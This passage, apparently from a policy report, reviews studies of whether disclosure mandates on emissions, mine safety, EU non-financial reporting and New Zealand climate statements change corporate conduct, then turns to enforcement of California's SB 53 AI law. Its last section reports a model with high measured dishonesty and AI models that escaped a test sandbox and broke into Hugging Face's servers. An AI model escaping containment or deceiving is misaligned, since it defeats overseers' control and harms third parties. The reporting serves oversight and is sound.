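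That is a much bigger effect than any of the emissions studies found, but selling shares is much easier than rebuilding a steelworks. When a pension fund sells an oil company's shares, somebody else buys them and the oil company can carry on as before. The sale reduces emissions only if it makes new projects harder to finance, and the 40% figure doesn't show whether that happened.

The mine-safety study has one of the cleaner designs. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety regulator already published these records, so the law disclosed no new information. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not SEC-registered. Inspectors' citations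 for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

The fall in productivity makes the result more believable, because real safety work takes time away from digging. The citations also come from federal inspectors, so a company can't reduce them by reporting more cautiously. But Congress passed the law after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010. The mine belonged to a listed company, and other listed owners might have become more careful even without the law.

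### What the rules had in common

In all these studies, researchers could count the outcome, and in most cases someone other than the company helped measure or check it.

| Rule | What the researchers counted | Who measured or checked it | Was it public before the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK emissions mandate, in the registry study | Tonnes emitted at each plant | Accredited outside verifiers | Yes, but plant by plant |
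| US reporting program, industrial facilities | Tonnes emitted at each facility | Facilities reported to the EPA; Tomar estimated earlier years | No comparable record |
| French rule for investors | Holdings in fossil fuel companies | Official statistics on securities | Not for each investor |
| US mine-safety rule | Citations and injuries | Federal inspectors issued the citations; mine operators reported injuries | Yes |

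In Britain and in the mines, independent records existed before and after the disclosure rules took effect. Researchers could use these records to measure the rules' effects. The records probably also made the rules work better, since official data could expose a company that understated its total. Even where outside checking was weaker, investors and competitors could see which companies were doing badly because they all reported in the same unit.

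Several estimates of the reduction cluster around 7% or 8%, but they corroborate each other less than they appear to, because Tomar and the power-plant study examined the same American program, and some figures refer to total emissions while others refer to emissions per unit of output. Tan and colleagues found a 7.5% fall in emission intensity in an international sample. They also found that mandates worked better when they dealt specifically with greenhouse gases rather than ESG topics in general, and when they spelled out which emissions to report.

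## What happened when companies had to describe their policies and governance

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) is a closer precedent for SB 53 than any of the emissions rules, because it mostly asked for descriptions and let companies choose which figures to publish. Studies of whether it changed companies' behaviour have found anything from no improvement to a 22% fall in emissions. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured behaviour.

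### More reports, but not always informative ones

Many more companies reported after the Directive. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* (Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues, 2022) covers listed non-financial companies in 17 EU countries. About 43% published a sustainability report or a sustainability section in their annual report from 2008 to 2014, and about two-thirds did from 2015 to 2018.

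Companies that already reported a lot changed less. Agostini and colleagues (2022) found that Italian companies that had covered sustainability in their annual reports wrote more about it once the Directive applied. Those that already published a separate sustainability report wrote about as much as before, or slightly less.

The late starters' reports also seem to have been worse. Accounting researchers looked at when 497 large European companies first published a substantial report that followed a recognised framework. Of these, 54 started voluntarily before the Directive applied and 51 started only afterwards. Another 173 had still not published such a report by 2020, but they may still have complied, because a page or two in the annual report could be enough.

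Companies that waited for the law used more boilerplate (stock phrases that would fit almost any company) once they started reporting. The gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares also widened, which suggests that some investors knew much more than others. Neither happened at the companies that started voluntarily. The researchers blamed the Directive's flexibility and weak enforcement. This explanation is plausible, but the groups are small and the companies that volunteered probably already had more good news to report.

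Enforcement was weak. Most member states added no penalties to those they already had for company reports, according to de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (*Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, 2024). Italy's fines ranged from €20,000 to €150,000, and in Bulgaria the maximum fine for a responsible individual was about €1,500.

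### Higher scores for social and environmental activity

Most studies of the Directive measure conduct with environmental and social scores from Refinitiv, a data company whose customers include investors. Refinitiv collects more than 750 data points on each company from company reports, campaign groups and the news media, and combines them into scores from 0 to 100. The social score covers the workforce, human rights, the community and product responsibility. The environmental score covers emissions, use of resources and product innovation.

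*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) used these scores to study corporate social responsibility (CSR), which is what companies do about social and environmental matters. It found that companies covered by the Directive increased their CSR activities before they had to report on them. Social activities rose from 2015 and overall activities from 2016, while the first compulsory reports covered the 2017 financial year. The increase was concentrated in companies that had previously done and reported little.

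This early rise came before companies published any compulsory reports, so readers' reactions to those reports could not have caused it. The timing is consistent both with companies paying more attention internally and with their fearing future criticism.

Investors also seem to have expected the Directive to be costly for companies. Grewal, Riedl and Serafeim (2019) looked at share prices around three events that made its adoption more likely. Covered companies lost about 0.8% of their value across the three events, and the losses were concentrated among those with weak records and little disclosure. For a company worth €10 billion, that is €80 million, far more than a report costs to write. Investors may have expected companies to spend money on better conduct, but they may also have expected the reports to contain bad news.

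Cuomo and colleagues adjusted for differences between companies and found that environmental scores were about 5 points higher, and social scores about 4 points higher, after the EU adopted the Directive in 2014. The unadjusted averages rose by only 1 and 2 points. Companies that started to report after 2014 gained about 2.5 points more than others on each score, and smaller companies gained more than larger ones.

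The main weakness of these estimates is that they compare European companies only with European companies in earlier years, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Fiechter and colleagues did more to rule this out, running tests to separate the Directive's effect from general European trends.

### Why a better score may only mean a better report

Scores based partly on company reports can rise when only the reports have changed. Suppose a rater awards 10 points for each of ten policies, and nothing for a policy it cannot find. A company has six of them but has published only three, so it scores 30. A new law then makes it describe all six, and its score doubles to 60, although the company has changed nothing except its report.

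Something like this may have happened to the only Greek company in de Villiers and colleagues' data. Its environmental score was zero every year from 2011 to 2015, then rose to 26 by 2019. Refinitiv probably had very little information about the company in the earlier years, since it's hard to believe that a large company did nothing about the environment for five years.

De Villiers and colleagues argue that Refinitiv measures performance rather than disclosure, because it also uses information from campaign groups and the media. This answers only part of the objection, because journalists may expose a factory that pollutes a river but seldom report that a company has adopted a diversity policy.

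The problem is most serious for the companies that showed the largest gains. Fiechter et al. and Cuomo et al. both found the biggest increases among companies that had reported little before. Those companies' scores would also rise most if the rater had simply learned more about them.

Fiechter and colleagues also looked at new CSR initiatives and improvements in what they call CSR infrastructure. They conclude that the increases were meaningful and went beyond greenwashing. New initiatives are better evidence than longer reports, but a company can create a committee and staff it properly without treating its workers any better, which would be a case of means-ends decoupling.

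### A comparison with American companies

De Villiers and colleagues used similar scores but reached a much less favorable conclusion. They compared 343 companies in the EU, excluding the UK, with 470 in the United States, which had no such rule. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared 2018–2020 with 2009–2013 and left out the years between as a transition period.

The average environmental score rose by about 11 points in Europe and 16 in the United States. Adjusted for company characteristics, European companies' environmental scores fell by an estimated 6.3 points relative to American ones. There was no significant difference in social scores. Scores from MSCI, another rating company, gave consistent results.

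Compulsory reporting should raise scores even when conduct stays the same, so it is surprising that European companies' scores fell relative to American ones. But American companies had more room to improve. Their average environmental score in 2013 was 32, compared with 58 in Europe, and a company with hardly any environmental policies can gain points by adopting the obvious ones. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel before 2014, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

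On the social measure, De Villiers and colleagues estimated a gain of 3.2 points for European companies, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 8. That range includes both zero and the 4 points that Cuomo and colleagues reported, so the data can't distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

Their yearly averages also show when European companies pulled ahead. The table gives the European average minus the American one, without any adjustment.

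| Score | 2009 | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 26.1 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Social | 11.4 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 15.5 |

Europe's lead on social scores grew by 4 points between 2013 and 2017, while companies were preparing for the Directive, and then shrank by about 2. The early growth fits what Fiechter and colleagues found, though the lead was already growing before 2013, at a slower rate. The later decline resembles what happened with the British emissions mandate, whose effect faded after two years. Europe's lead on environmental scores never grew much, and American companies did most of their catching up after 2017.

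De Villiers and colleagues offer Britain's 2015 Modern Slavery Act as a different explanation for the earlier positive result. Nearly a third of the European companies that Fiechter and colleagues studied were British. When de Villiers and colleagues added British companies to their own sample, the social gain became significant, but only at the 10% level. Adding companies makes any estimate more precise, so this is weak evidence that the British ones were responsible. Even if they were, the Act's best-known duty for large companies is to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains, which is another disclosure rule.

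The claim that disclosure mandates are "unlikely to successfully improve practice anywhere in the world" goes well beyond the evidence. De Villiers and colleagues base it on a single directive, and they list three reasons that directive was weak: it had no specific guidelines on content, did not always require assurance, and carried small penalties.

There is some evidence against one of these reasons. Cuomo and colleagues found that companies in member states that required outside assurance improved no more than other companies. Their estimates rule out an extra gain of more than about 1 point on either score. However, they had only a few years of data, and a check that stops companies from exaggerating could lower their scores while improving their conduct.

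### More activities, no less misconduct

A company can adopt many good policies and still do harm. Jackson and colleagues (2020) measured the two separately for companies in 24 OECD countries. Companies in countries with compulsory non-financial reporting took up significantly more corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, but their irresponsible conduct did not decrease. Companies' activities also became more alike over time.

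Cuomo and colleagues describe this as a study of the NFRD, but de Villiers and colleagues point out that the data run from 2002 to 2014 and end before the Directive took effect. The study is therefore evidence about older national rules, which had the same aim. The result is what one would expect if companies copied each other's policies and left their riskier business unchanged.

Reporting rules can bring misconduct to light, so recorded misconduct might stay level while the real amount falls. Growing similarity between companies also need not be a bad sign if the worst ones are catching up, as seems to have happened with British emissions.

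The results were more encouraging in China, which from 2008 required some listed companies to publish CSR reports. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) found that industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where the most affected companies were based. The companies' profits also fell, by about a quarter relative to their assets, which suggests that they spent money on more than the reports. De Villiers and colleagues consider the causal link unclear, and Chinese companies may have treated the rule as a sign that the government wanted less pollution.

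### Emissions, waste and water

*Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* (Ernst, 2025) looked at physical quantities rather than ratings. The data came from Trucost, which also supplied the Scope 3 estimates in the British supply-chain study. The paper compared EU companies that met the Directive's size thresholds with American companies that operated only in the United States, using 15,414 yearly observations from 2010 to 2021. Its main method predicted what each European company would have emitted without the Directive, allowing for events that affected some companies more than others.

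By this method, the Directive cut European companies' total emissions by 22%. A more conventional difference-in-differences estimate gives about 17%. By the main method, waste fell 21%, while water use showed no clear change. The reductions grew from 2016 onwards, as more member states turned the Directive into national law.

These figures are surprisingly large. Emissions fell by about 8% under Britain's mandate, and it would be odd if a rule that let companies choose their own figures had worked more than twice as well.

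The reductions also came in sectors with lower emissions. Total emissions fell by about 22% at financial companies and 25% at health care companies, but Ernst found no significant effect in energy, materials or utilities, the sectors with the highest average emissions. The average financial company in the data was responsible for about 355,000 tonnes a year, so a 22% cut removes about 78,000 tonnes. An average energy company could achieve the same reduction by cutting its emissions by 0.6%.

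Ernst's breakdown by scope is harder to interpret because it lists Scope 1 as only 4% of utilities' emissions, although power companies burn large amounts of fuel themselves. The columns may be in the wrong order, in which case the effects by scope could be wrong too.

Some of the overall reduction may have had other causes. The price of permits in the EU's emissions trading system rose steeply after 2017, and no American company in the comparison group had to buy them. Ernst used crude oil import prices to allow for differences between countries, but these seem unlikely to reflect the rise in permit prices. A reduction that grew as permits became more expensive would look much the same as one that grew as more countries wrote the Directive into national law.

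Ernst also tried the test on 2,017 Japanese and Swiss companies, which had no reason to respond to the Directive unless they did business in the EU. Their emissions appeared to fall as well. Ernst argues that this can't reflect a general international trend, because these companies were already on a different path before 2016. That makes them a poor comparison group, but it doesn't rule out an international trend that reached Japan and Switzerland a few years earlier.

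The emissions data are also a problem. Trucost uses a company's own figures where they exist and estimates the rest, so when a company starts to publish, its recorded emissions can rise or fall even if its actual emissions stay the same. Ernst adjusted for this with a single correction for the average difference between estimates and published figures, but the difference surely varies from one company to another.

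### How much of the disagreement comes from measurement

| Study | Companies compared | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter and colleagues | Companies under the Directive, many of them British, up to its first reporting year | Refinitiv scores; new initiatives; CSR infrastructure | More activity, starting early |
| Cuomo and colleagues | Companies in 17 EU countries, before and after 2014 | Refinitiv scores | Up by about 5 points (environmental) and 4 points (social) |
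| De Villiers and colleagues | EU companies without British ones, against American companies | Refinitiv and MSCI scores | Environmental scores down 6.3 points; social result unclear |
| Ernst | EU companies, against purely American ones | Tonnes of emissions and waste, partly estimated | Emissions down 17–22%; waste down 21% by the main method |

The two comparisons with American companies disagree most sharply. In one, European companies' environmental scores got worse relative to those of American companies, and in the other, their emissions improved. Both findings can be true because a company can raise its score by adopting environmental policies as well as by polluting less, and American companies had more policies left to adopt.

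The choice of American companies for comparison may matter as much as the choice of measure. Ernst reports evidence that the Directive also affected American companies with operations in the EU, and De Villiers and colleagues did not remove such companies from their comparison group. If the Directive improved both groups, the comparison would understate its effect. But that can't explain the whole 6.3-point fall unless the Directive improved American companies more than European ones.

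De Villiers and colleagues kept only European companies that Refinitiv had rated every year since 2009. This stops newly added companies from distorting the averages, but companies rated that early were probably large and already used to scrutiny. Arvidsson and Dumay (2022) likewise found no improvement after 2015 at 27 large, listed Swedish companies. If the Directive mainly affected small companies that had done little before, as the more positive studies suggest, samples like these would miss much of its effect.

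Differences in measurement therefore explain much of the disagreement over environmental performance. They explain less of it over social performance, where the studies mostly used the same scores and their estimates overlap. The best-supported effect is that companies with few policies adopted more of them, often before they had to report. The evidence that these companies also did less harm is much weaker, because it depends on Ernst's emissions data, which are partly estimated.

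A better test would apply both measures to the same companies, using independently verified pollution records. Researchers could do this for the heaviest emitters under the NFRD with the EU registry behind the British 8% estimate. Ernst found no significant fall in these companies' total emissions.

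## Surveys and interviews with the people who write and read the reports

Emissions records can show that a company pollutes less, but not whether its new climate committee contributed to the reduction. The people who sit on the committee or write its reports are better placed to know, though they are not neutral. A sustainability manager's job may depend on the reporting rules, and the finance director has to pay for compliance.

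The most extensive study is from New Zealand, where about 170 listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers had to publish climate statements based on the TCFD recommendations from the 2023 financial year. *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) was prepared for the External Reporting Board, which wrote the standards and funded the work. It draws on surveys of 70 people at the end of 2023 and 48 in the third quarter of 2025, and on interviews with 20 organisations in 2023 and 18 in 2025.

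### What changed inside companies

In the 2025 survey, forty people at reporting organisations rated how much the rules had affected different parts of their work, from 0 (no impact) to 10 (significant impact).

| Area | Companies | Investors, lenders and insurers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and transparency | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Considering climate in decisions | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Carbon reduction initiatives | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
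| Work with stakeholders on climate | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Products and services | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Adapting to climate change | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| More sustainable business practices | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Respondents gave the rules the most credit for changing the reports, moderate credit for bringing climate into decisions, and less for changing what the organisation does. These scores may be too high, because the scale had no negative end and someone who thought reporting had taken time away from cutting emissions had no way to say so. The 2023 scores were similar, but only organisations that already reported voluntarily could answer that year, so the two surveys can't show a trend.

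The answers also come from at most about a quarter of the organisations under the rules. The researchers looked for people involved in the reporting, who see more of the reports than of the rest of the business, and nobody at board level answered in 2025. During the 2025 survey, the government announced that it would exempt more than half of the organisations, and some told the researchers that this had discouraged them from taking part.

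In 2023, interviewees could not point to any effect on decisions or investment, according to interim results from the External Reporting Board. By 2025 they described more scrutiny from boards, more cooperation between departments and more thought about long-term risks. Some said the reports helped them argue for climate projects, mostly at organisations already working on them. But many said climate reporting was still separate from corporate strategy and financial planning.

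The standards also require disclosures about executive pay. In scoring the published statements, Gehricke and colleagues counted this requirement as met even when a company disclosed that it had no link between pay and climate metrics, so a better score on this item doesn't mean that more managers are paid to reduce emissions.

British firms gave their regulator a similar account. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025) consulted trade associations and seven of the asset managers, insurers and pension providers under its climate disclosure rules. The firms said the rules had helped them treat climate change as a material risk, build expertise and bring climate into their strategies. This is weak evidence, since firms have a reason to tell a regulator that they take its rules seriously. The UK government plans to review its separate law for companies at the end of 2027.

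There is even less on the CSRD. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More than Reporting* combines a literature review with twelve company interviews, and gives examples of reporting that led to internal changes and then to lower costs or higher revenue. Its purpose was to find out how reporting can create value, so it can show that this happens but not how often. In the *2025 CSRD Pulse Check Survey* by Datamaran, which sells software for identifying material impacts, risks and opportunities, over 54% of respondents ranked that task as the most useful part of the work for internal decisions.

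### Scenario analysis in practice

Scenario analysis is the part of the TCFD template that should come closest to a strategic decision. A company imagines several futures, works out what each would do to its business and considers what to change. Charnock (2021), in *Climate Scenario Analysis*, describes how this went at 16 of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. The research team interviewed 44 people between June and August 2021 for the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees corporate reporting. The process usually went like this:

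1. A team from sustainability, finance and risk chose the scenarios, most often three: one that limits warming to about 1.5°C, one with much more warming, and one based on current policies.
2. Workshops narrowed a long list of possible effects down to the few that mattered most. One utility started with ten and kept three.
3. The team estimated how these would affect the company's sites, suppliers and costs.
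4. It presented the results to senior managers, the risk and audit committees and the board, who discussed what to do.

Most companies used the results only to manage particular risks. In four interviews, teams said they had discussed, but not yet decided, whether to move the business away from carbon-intensive sectors.

Smaller decisions are easier to find. Companies that identified threats to crops or raw materials often invested in alternatives or looked for new suppliers. One utility designed a risk template for each site so that managers could pass the worst problems up to the company's main risk register. But scenario analysis can get credit for plans that came before it. An interviewee at a materials company said it had begun planning its investment in new technology long before climate risk became fashionable.

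Having to publish the results helped in some ways, as the internal-attention theory predicts. For example, someone at a communications company used the annual disclosure to make divisions commit in writing to which climate effects would hurt them most.

Publication also did some harm. The chief financial officer had resisted in all three cases where an interviewed team had tried to publish financial effects. One interviewee worried that the duty to disclose "discourages business divisions from bringing us the worst-case scenarios". Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing predicts a similar effect.

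These 16 companies were early adopters, and only one of them treated the exercise as box-ticking. Interviewees expected more box-ticking from companies that had waited for the rules. If scenario analysis rarely influenced strategy even among the early adopters, it probably did so less often elsewhere. Charnock also sent a survey to all 350 companies and got 20 usable replies.

Later evidence is not much more encouraging. In 2025, New Zealand interviewees were still struggling to make global scenarios specific to their own companies, and many relied on consultants, which limited what their staff learned. *Corporate competition in climate scenario analysis*, an interview study from Taiwan, describes large companies competing to display scenario results while leaving out the information that mattered. *The (mis)use of scenarios in fossil fuel and industry climate disclosures*, by the advocacy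 group ACCR, objects that major emitters have used scenarios to claim that they are in line with the Paris Agreement while approving new fossil fuel projects.

### What the reports cost

The best cost figures also come from New Zealand. The External Reporting Board's *NZ Climate Statement Reporting Survey Results* reports a survey of companies in the NZX 50, the country's main share index, taken after they published their first climate statements. Only 38% of them, about 19 companies, replied. The median respondent's external costs were between NZ$251,000 and NZ$300,000, not counting staff time.

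Companies gave a single figure for everything they bought, so the money can't be divided between data, consultants and assurance. The survey does show how common each type of work was:

- **Data and drafting:** Sustainability teams typically spent more than 100 hours. One company put its team's time at 600 hours, and another estimated 2,000 hours across all its staff.
- **Consultants:** 63% used consultants or other outside advisers, apart from lawyers and assurers.
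- **Assurance:** 74% obtained limited assurance and 5% a full audit. Several expected this cost to rise.
- **Legal review:** 95% had lawyers check the statement. One respondent blamed the legal costs on the fact that directors were personally liable for it.

Board members together spent a median of 26 to 30 hours on the statement. On a board of seven, that is about four hours each, enough to read and discuss a 35-page document. This suggests that the reported increase in board scrutiny was modest.

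Other surveys give a similar range. B2B News' *NZ firms question value of climate reporting rules* (2025) describes a survey of 14 reporting organisations that spent between NZ$100,000 and NZ$1 million a year. The stock exchange operator NZX spent NZ$550,000 and the logistics company Mainfreight NZ$250,000. In the official evaluation, most respondents put their internal costs and their external costs each at under NZ$250,000, and most of the few with costs above NZ$500,000 had started reporting only when the law required it. Companies that wanted weaker rules had a reason to give high figures, but the surveys' results are similar enough to trust the rough scale.

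The first-year figures leave out some of the hardest work. About 60% of the NZX 50 respondents used a temporary exemption from reporting Scope 3 emissions, and 90% used one for transition planning. The NZ Herald reported that the standard setter called transition planning the "so what?" of the regime, because it covers what a company will do about the risks it has found. Most of these companies therefore spent a good deal on describing their risks before they had to say how they would respond.

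### Does reporting displace the work itself?

Many people who work on corporate climate policy suspect that reporting takes effort away from climate action. The World Economic Forum's *Strategies to achieve climate progress and other things we learned* (2022), based on interviews with 30 corporate professionals, reports that in the more frustrating cases "the task of reporting often overwhelms the task of transition". This happened at companies with no agreed climate strategy, while companies with a clear strategy used the metrics to pursue it.

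The burden of these hours seems to depend on the size of the company or team that does the work. Two thousand hours is roughly one employee's working year, which a large company would hardly notice. But 600 hours is about a tenth of the working year for a sustainability team of three, who would often otherwise be looking for ways to cut emissions. The New Zealand interviews support this, since organisations with fewer resources tended to concentrate on compliance.

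These surveys do not prove displacement, because they did not count the emissions projects that companies delayed or dropped to write reports. The fall in emissions under the British mandate is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but that mandate required companies to report only a few figures, which is much less work than writing a 35-page climate statement.

### What investors say and what they do

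Companies have good reason to doubt that many investors read their reports. Only 47% of the NZX 50 respondents had received any investor questions about their climate statement, usually from no more than three investors. One company had held more than 45 investor meetings since publishing its statement, and no investor had mentioned it. Companies rated the statement's value to investors at a median of 6 out of 10, but about a third rated it 1 or 2. Firms also told the FCA that retail investors rarely responded to their reports, although the regulator found that the reports on individual funds were often hard to find.

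Low readership may understate the reports' influence. Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies and often get climate information from data providers, who do read the reports. According to Linklaters' *FRC review*, investors who had looked at the reports themselves told a British regulator that TCFD reporting was often non-specific and poorly connected to companies' plans.

Investors give fairly positive answers when researchers ask about their own conduct. In New Zealand's 2025 survey, 41% of the 17 investors (about seven) said that they considered climate change in all their investments, mainly by excluding certain companies and talking to the ones they held. The evidence on lenders is even more limited, since the survey included three and each round of interviews included one bank.

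In late 2024, the investor group IGCC and two partners ran a larger survey of 27 investors, who together manage more than half of New Zealand's assets (IGCC, 2025). Although 91% said their boards were aware of climate risk, the investors remained cautious about changing their investments, according to Scoop's *New Zealand Investors Strengthen Climate Commitments, But Action Still Lags Behind Opportunity* (2025). An earlier round, in 2023, drew only 13 replies. Many fund managers were busy with their first climate reports at the time (Scoop, 2025).

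Fund holdings are a better test than survey or interview answers, because a fund manager can sell a polluting company's shares in a day. Gehricke and colleagues compiled the shareholdings of 673 New Zealand funds and compared those that had to report with those that did not. After the rules took effect, the carbon intensity of holdings fell by about 33 points for exempt funds and about 24 for reporting funds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reporting funds' environmental scores improved slightly more than exempt funds' scores, by about 1 point, after the government announced the rules.

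The evaluation's conclusion that the rules are already changing how New Zealand funds invest is based on an improvement across the whole market. The rules could have caused that improvement if exempt funds copied the funds that had to report. But most of the shares were in foreign companies, and a fund that never traded could show a lower carbon intensity because those companies became cleaner. This also casts some doubt on the earlier finding, cited by Bax and colleagues, that compulsory reporting moved New Zealand investors towards lower-carbon assets.

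Research from other countries shows a similar gap between what investors say and what they hold. Gehricke and colleagues cite studies finding that investors who signed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment did not have much more sustainable portfolios, and that funds with "sustainable" labels were often no more sustainable than others. Investors seem to respond more when they must publish a narrow fact about themselves. When California made insurers disclose their fossil fuel investments in 2016, the insurers cut those investments by 20% relative to funds outside the rule.

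## Outside checks, enforcement and false statements

The surveys and interviews depend mostly on what companies say about themselves. Assurers can make overclaiming riskier by checking a company's statements before readers rely on them, and regulators and courts can do so by punishing false ones afterwards.

### What assurers do

An assurance engagement on a sustainability report usually has four stages:

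1. The company and the assurer agree on what to check, which may be only a few figures, and on the measuring rules, such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.
2. The assurer learns how the company produces the figures, works out where errors are likely, and decides how large an error would matter to readers.
3. The assurer gathers evidence.
4. The assurer asks the company to correct any errors and writes a conclusion.

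Limited and reasonable assurance differ mostly in how much evidence the assurer gathers. In a limited engagement, the assurer mainly interviews staff and looks for figures that seem odd. Suppose a factory reports 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, down from 12,500. The manager explains that output fell by a fifth, the production records show the same drop, and the assurer accepts the explanation. In a reasonable engagement, the assurer would also test the company's controls and recalculate emissions from a sample of gas bills. This might reveal that the factory had left its second gas meter out of the total.

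In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer gives an opinion that the figures are right in all material respects, while in a limited one it reports only that it found nothing to suggest they are materially wrong. A reader who sees only "independently assured" can't tell which kind of assurance the company got.

There is some evidence that assurance improves accuracy. *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with assurance more often issued restatements, which correct figures already published. This suggests that assurers found mistakes. *Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi) found that assured companies' reported emissions tracked their business activity more closely. Companies that take measurement seriously may also be more likely to hire assurers, so assurance probably explains only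 part of these differences.

Assurance of a process is less informative, because minutes can confirm that a climate committee met without showing whether it changed any decision.

A formal check can be badly misleading, as the case of the Brazilian mining company Vale shows. Vale stated in its sustainability reports that outside experts had certified all its dams as stable, so an assurer who checked only that every dam had a certificate would have found nothing wrong. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued Vale in 2022, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates, and Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023.

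### Greenwashing cases that succeeded

Mercer, which runs pension funds in Australia, said on its website that seven "Sustainable Plus" investment options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels such as thermal coal. The Australian financial regulator, ASIC, found that the options held shares in 15 fossil fuel companies, including BHP and Glencore, as well as 15 alcohol companies and 19 gambling companies. Mercer admitted that it had misled people, and the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million in August 2024. This sort of claim is the easiest to disprove, because ASIC could check Mercer's published exclusions against a list of shares without anyone having to decide what "sustainable" means.

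The case against DWS, the asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, is closer to SB 53 because it concerned a process. DWS advertised that ESG was in its "DNA" and that its staff followed set policies for considering it when choosing investments. Desiree Fixler, its former head of sustainability, said publicly in 2021 that the company had exaggerated. The SEC then investigated and found that DWS had not properly implemented parts of its own policy. DWS's American subsidiary paid $19 million in September 2023 without admitting or denying the findings.

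German police searched DWS's offices in May 2022. Frankfurt prosecutors concluded that the company's claims to be a leader in ESG did not match reality, and in April 2025 they fined it €25 million, which DWS accepted. Investigators needed an insider's account and the power to demand internal records, because no outsider could have proved the mismatch from the published policy.

Courts can also judge a claim about the future if the company's current plans contradict it. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the oil company TotalEnergies in 2022 over its claims that it aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition. The evidence against these claims was the company's own strategy of producing more oil and gas. In October 2025 a Paris court found that the claims misled consumers, but rejected other complaints, including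 those about the company's promotion of natural gas and biofuels.

The court ordered TotalEnergies to pay each group €8,000 in damages, a trivial sum for an oil company. It also ordered the company to remove the claims, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay, and to publish a link to the judgment on its website.

### Companies that said less

Stricter rules on false claims can also make companies say less, as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts. In June 2024 Canada changed its competition law to require companies to have evidence for their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, responded by removing almost everything from its website and blamed the new law. The timing and the stated reason make this better evidence of the effect than most, but it doesn't show whether the deleted claims were false or just expensive to defend.

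Surveys suggest the habit is fairly common. South Pole, which sells carbon credits, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. Its next survey found that more than half of companies were cutting back on climate communication. South Pole earns money when companies talk about climate, so it has a reason to worry about silence. American companies also had a political reason to say less, since several states had attacked ESG investing.

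A company can improve its disclosure by claiming less. DWS reported €459 billion of "ESG integrated" assets for 2020. For 2021, it used a stricter definition and reported about €115 billion of ESG assets, a figure that was probably more useful to investors.

### Complaints and enforcement under SB 53

The first well-documented breach of an AI framework happened too early for SB 53 to apply. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the MASK honesty test, about a week after setting its limit at 50%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Drew reported the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the same week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

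In February 2026, the Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog for which Gallagher writes, made the first public allegation under SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to add safeguards against misalignment to models with this rating, but had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

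OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not been shown to do so. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on proxies. Several outside critics who read the framework thought the wording was clear.

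Even if the reading OpenAI offers in its defence is right, a developer that can settle ambiguities in its own favour at release isn't very tightly constrained. The California State Assembly describes an exemption for good-faith mistakes that covers false statements but does not appear to cover failure to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might still be a violation. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

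Gallagher describes a similar dispute with Google that month, though not as a formal complaint under SB 53. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An update to its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google at first said the older model's evaluations applied, but later said it had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report.

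In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the models were undergoing a safety evaluation at the time. The State Assembly's analysis shows that the legislature had limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. The legislature also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

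The Midas Project made its second allegation in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal document under SB 53, says the company will place each new model in a risk tier for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

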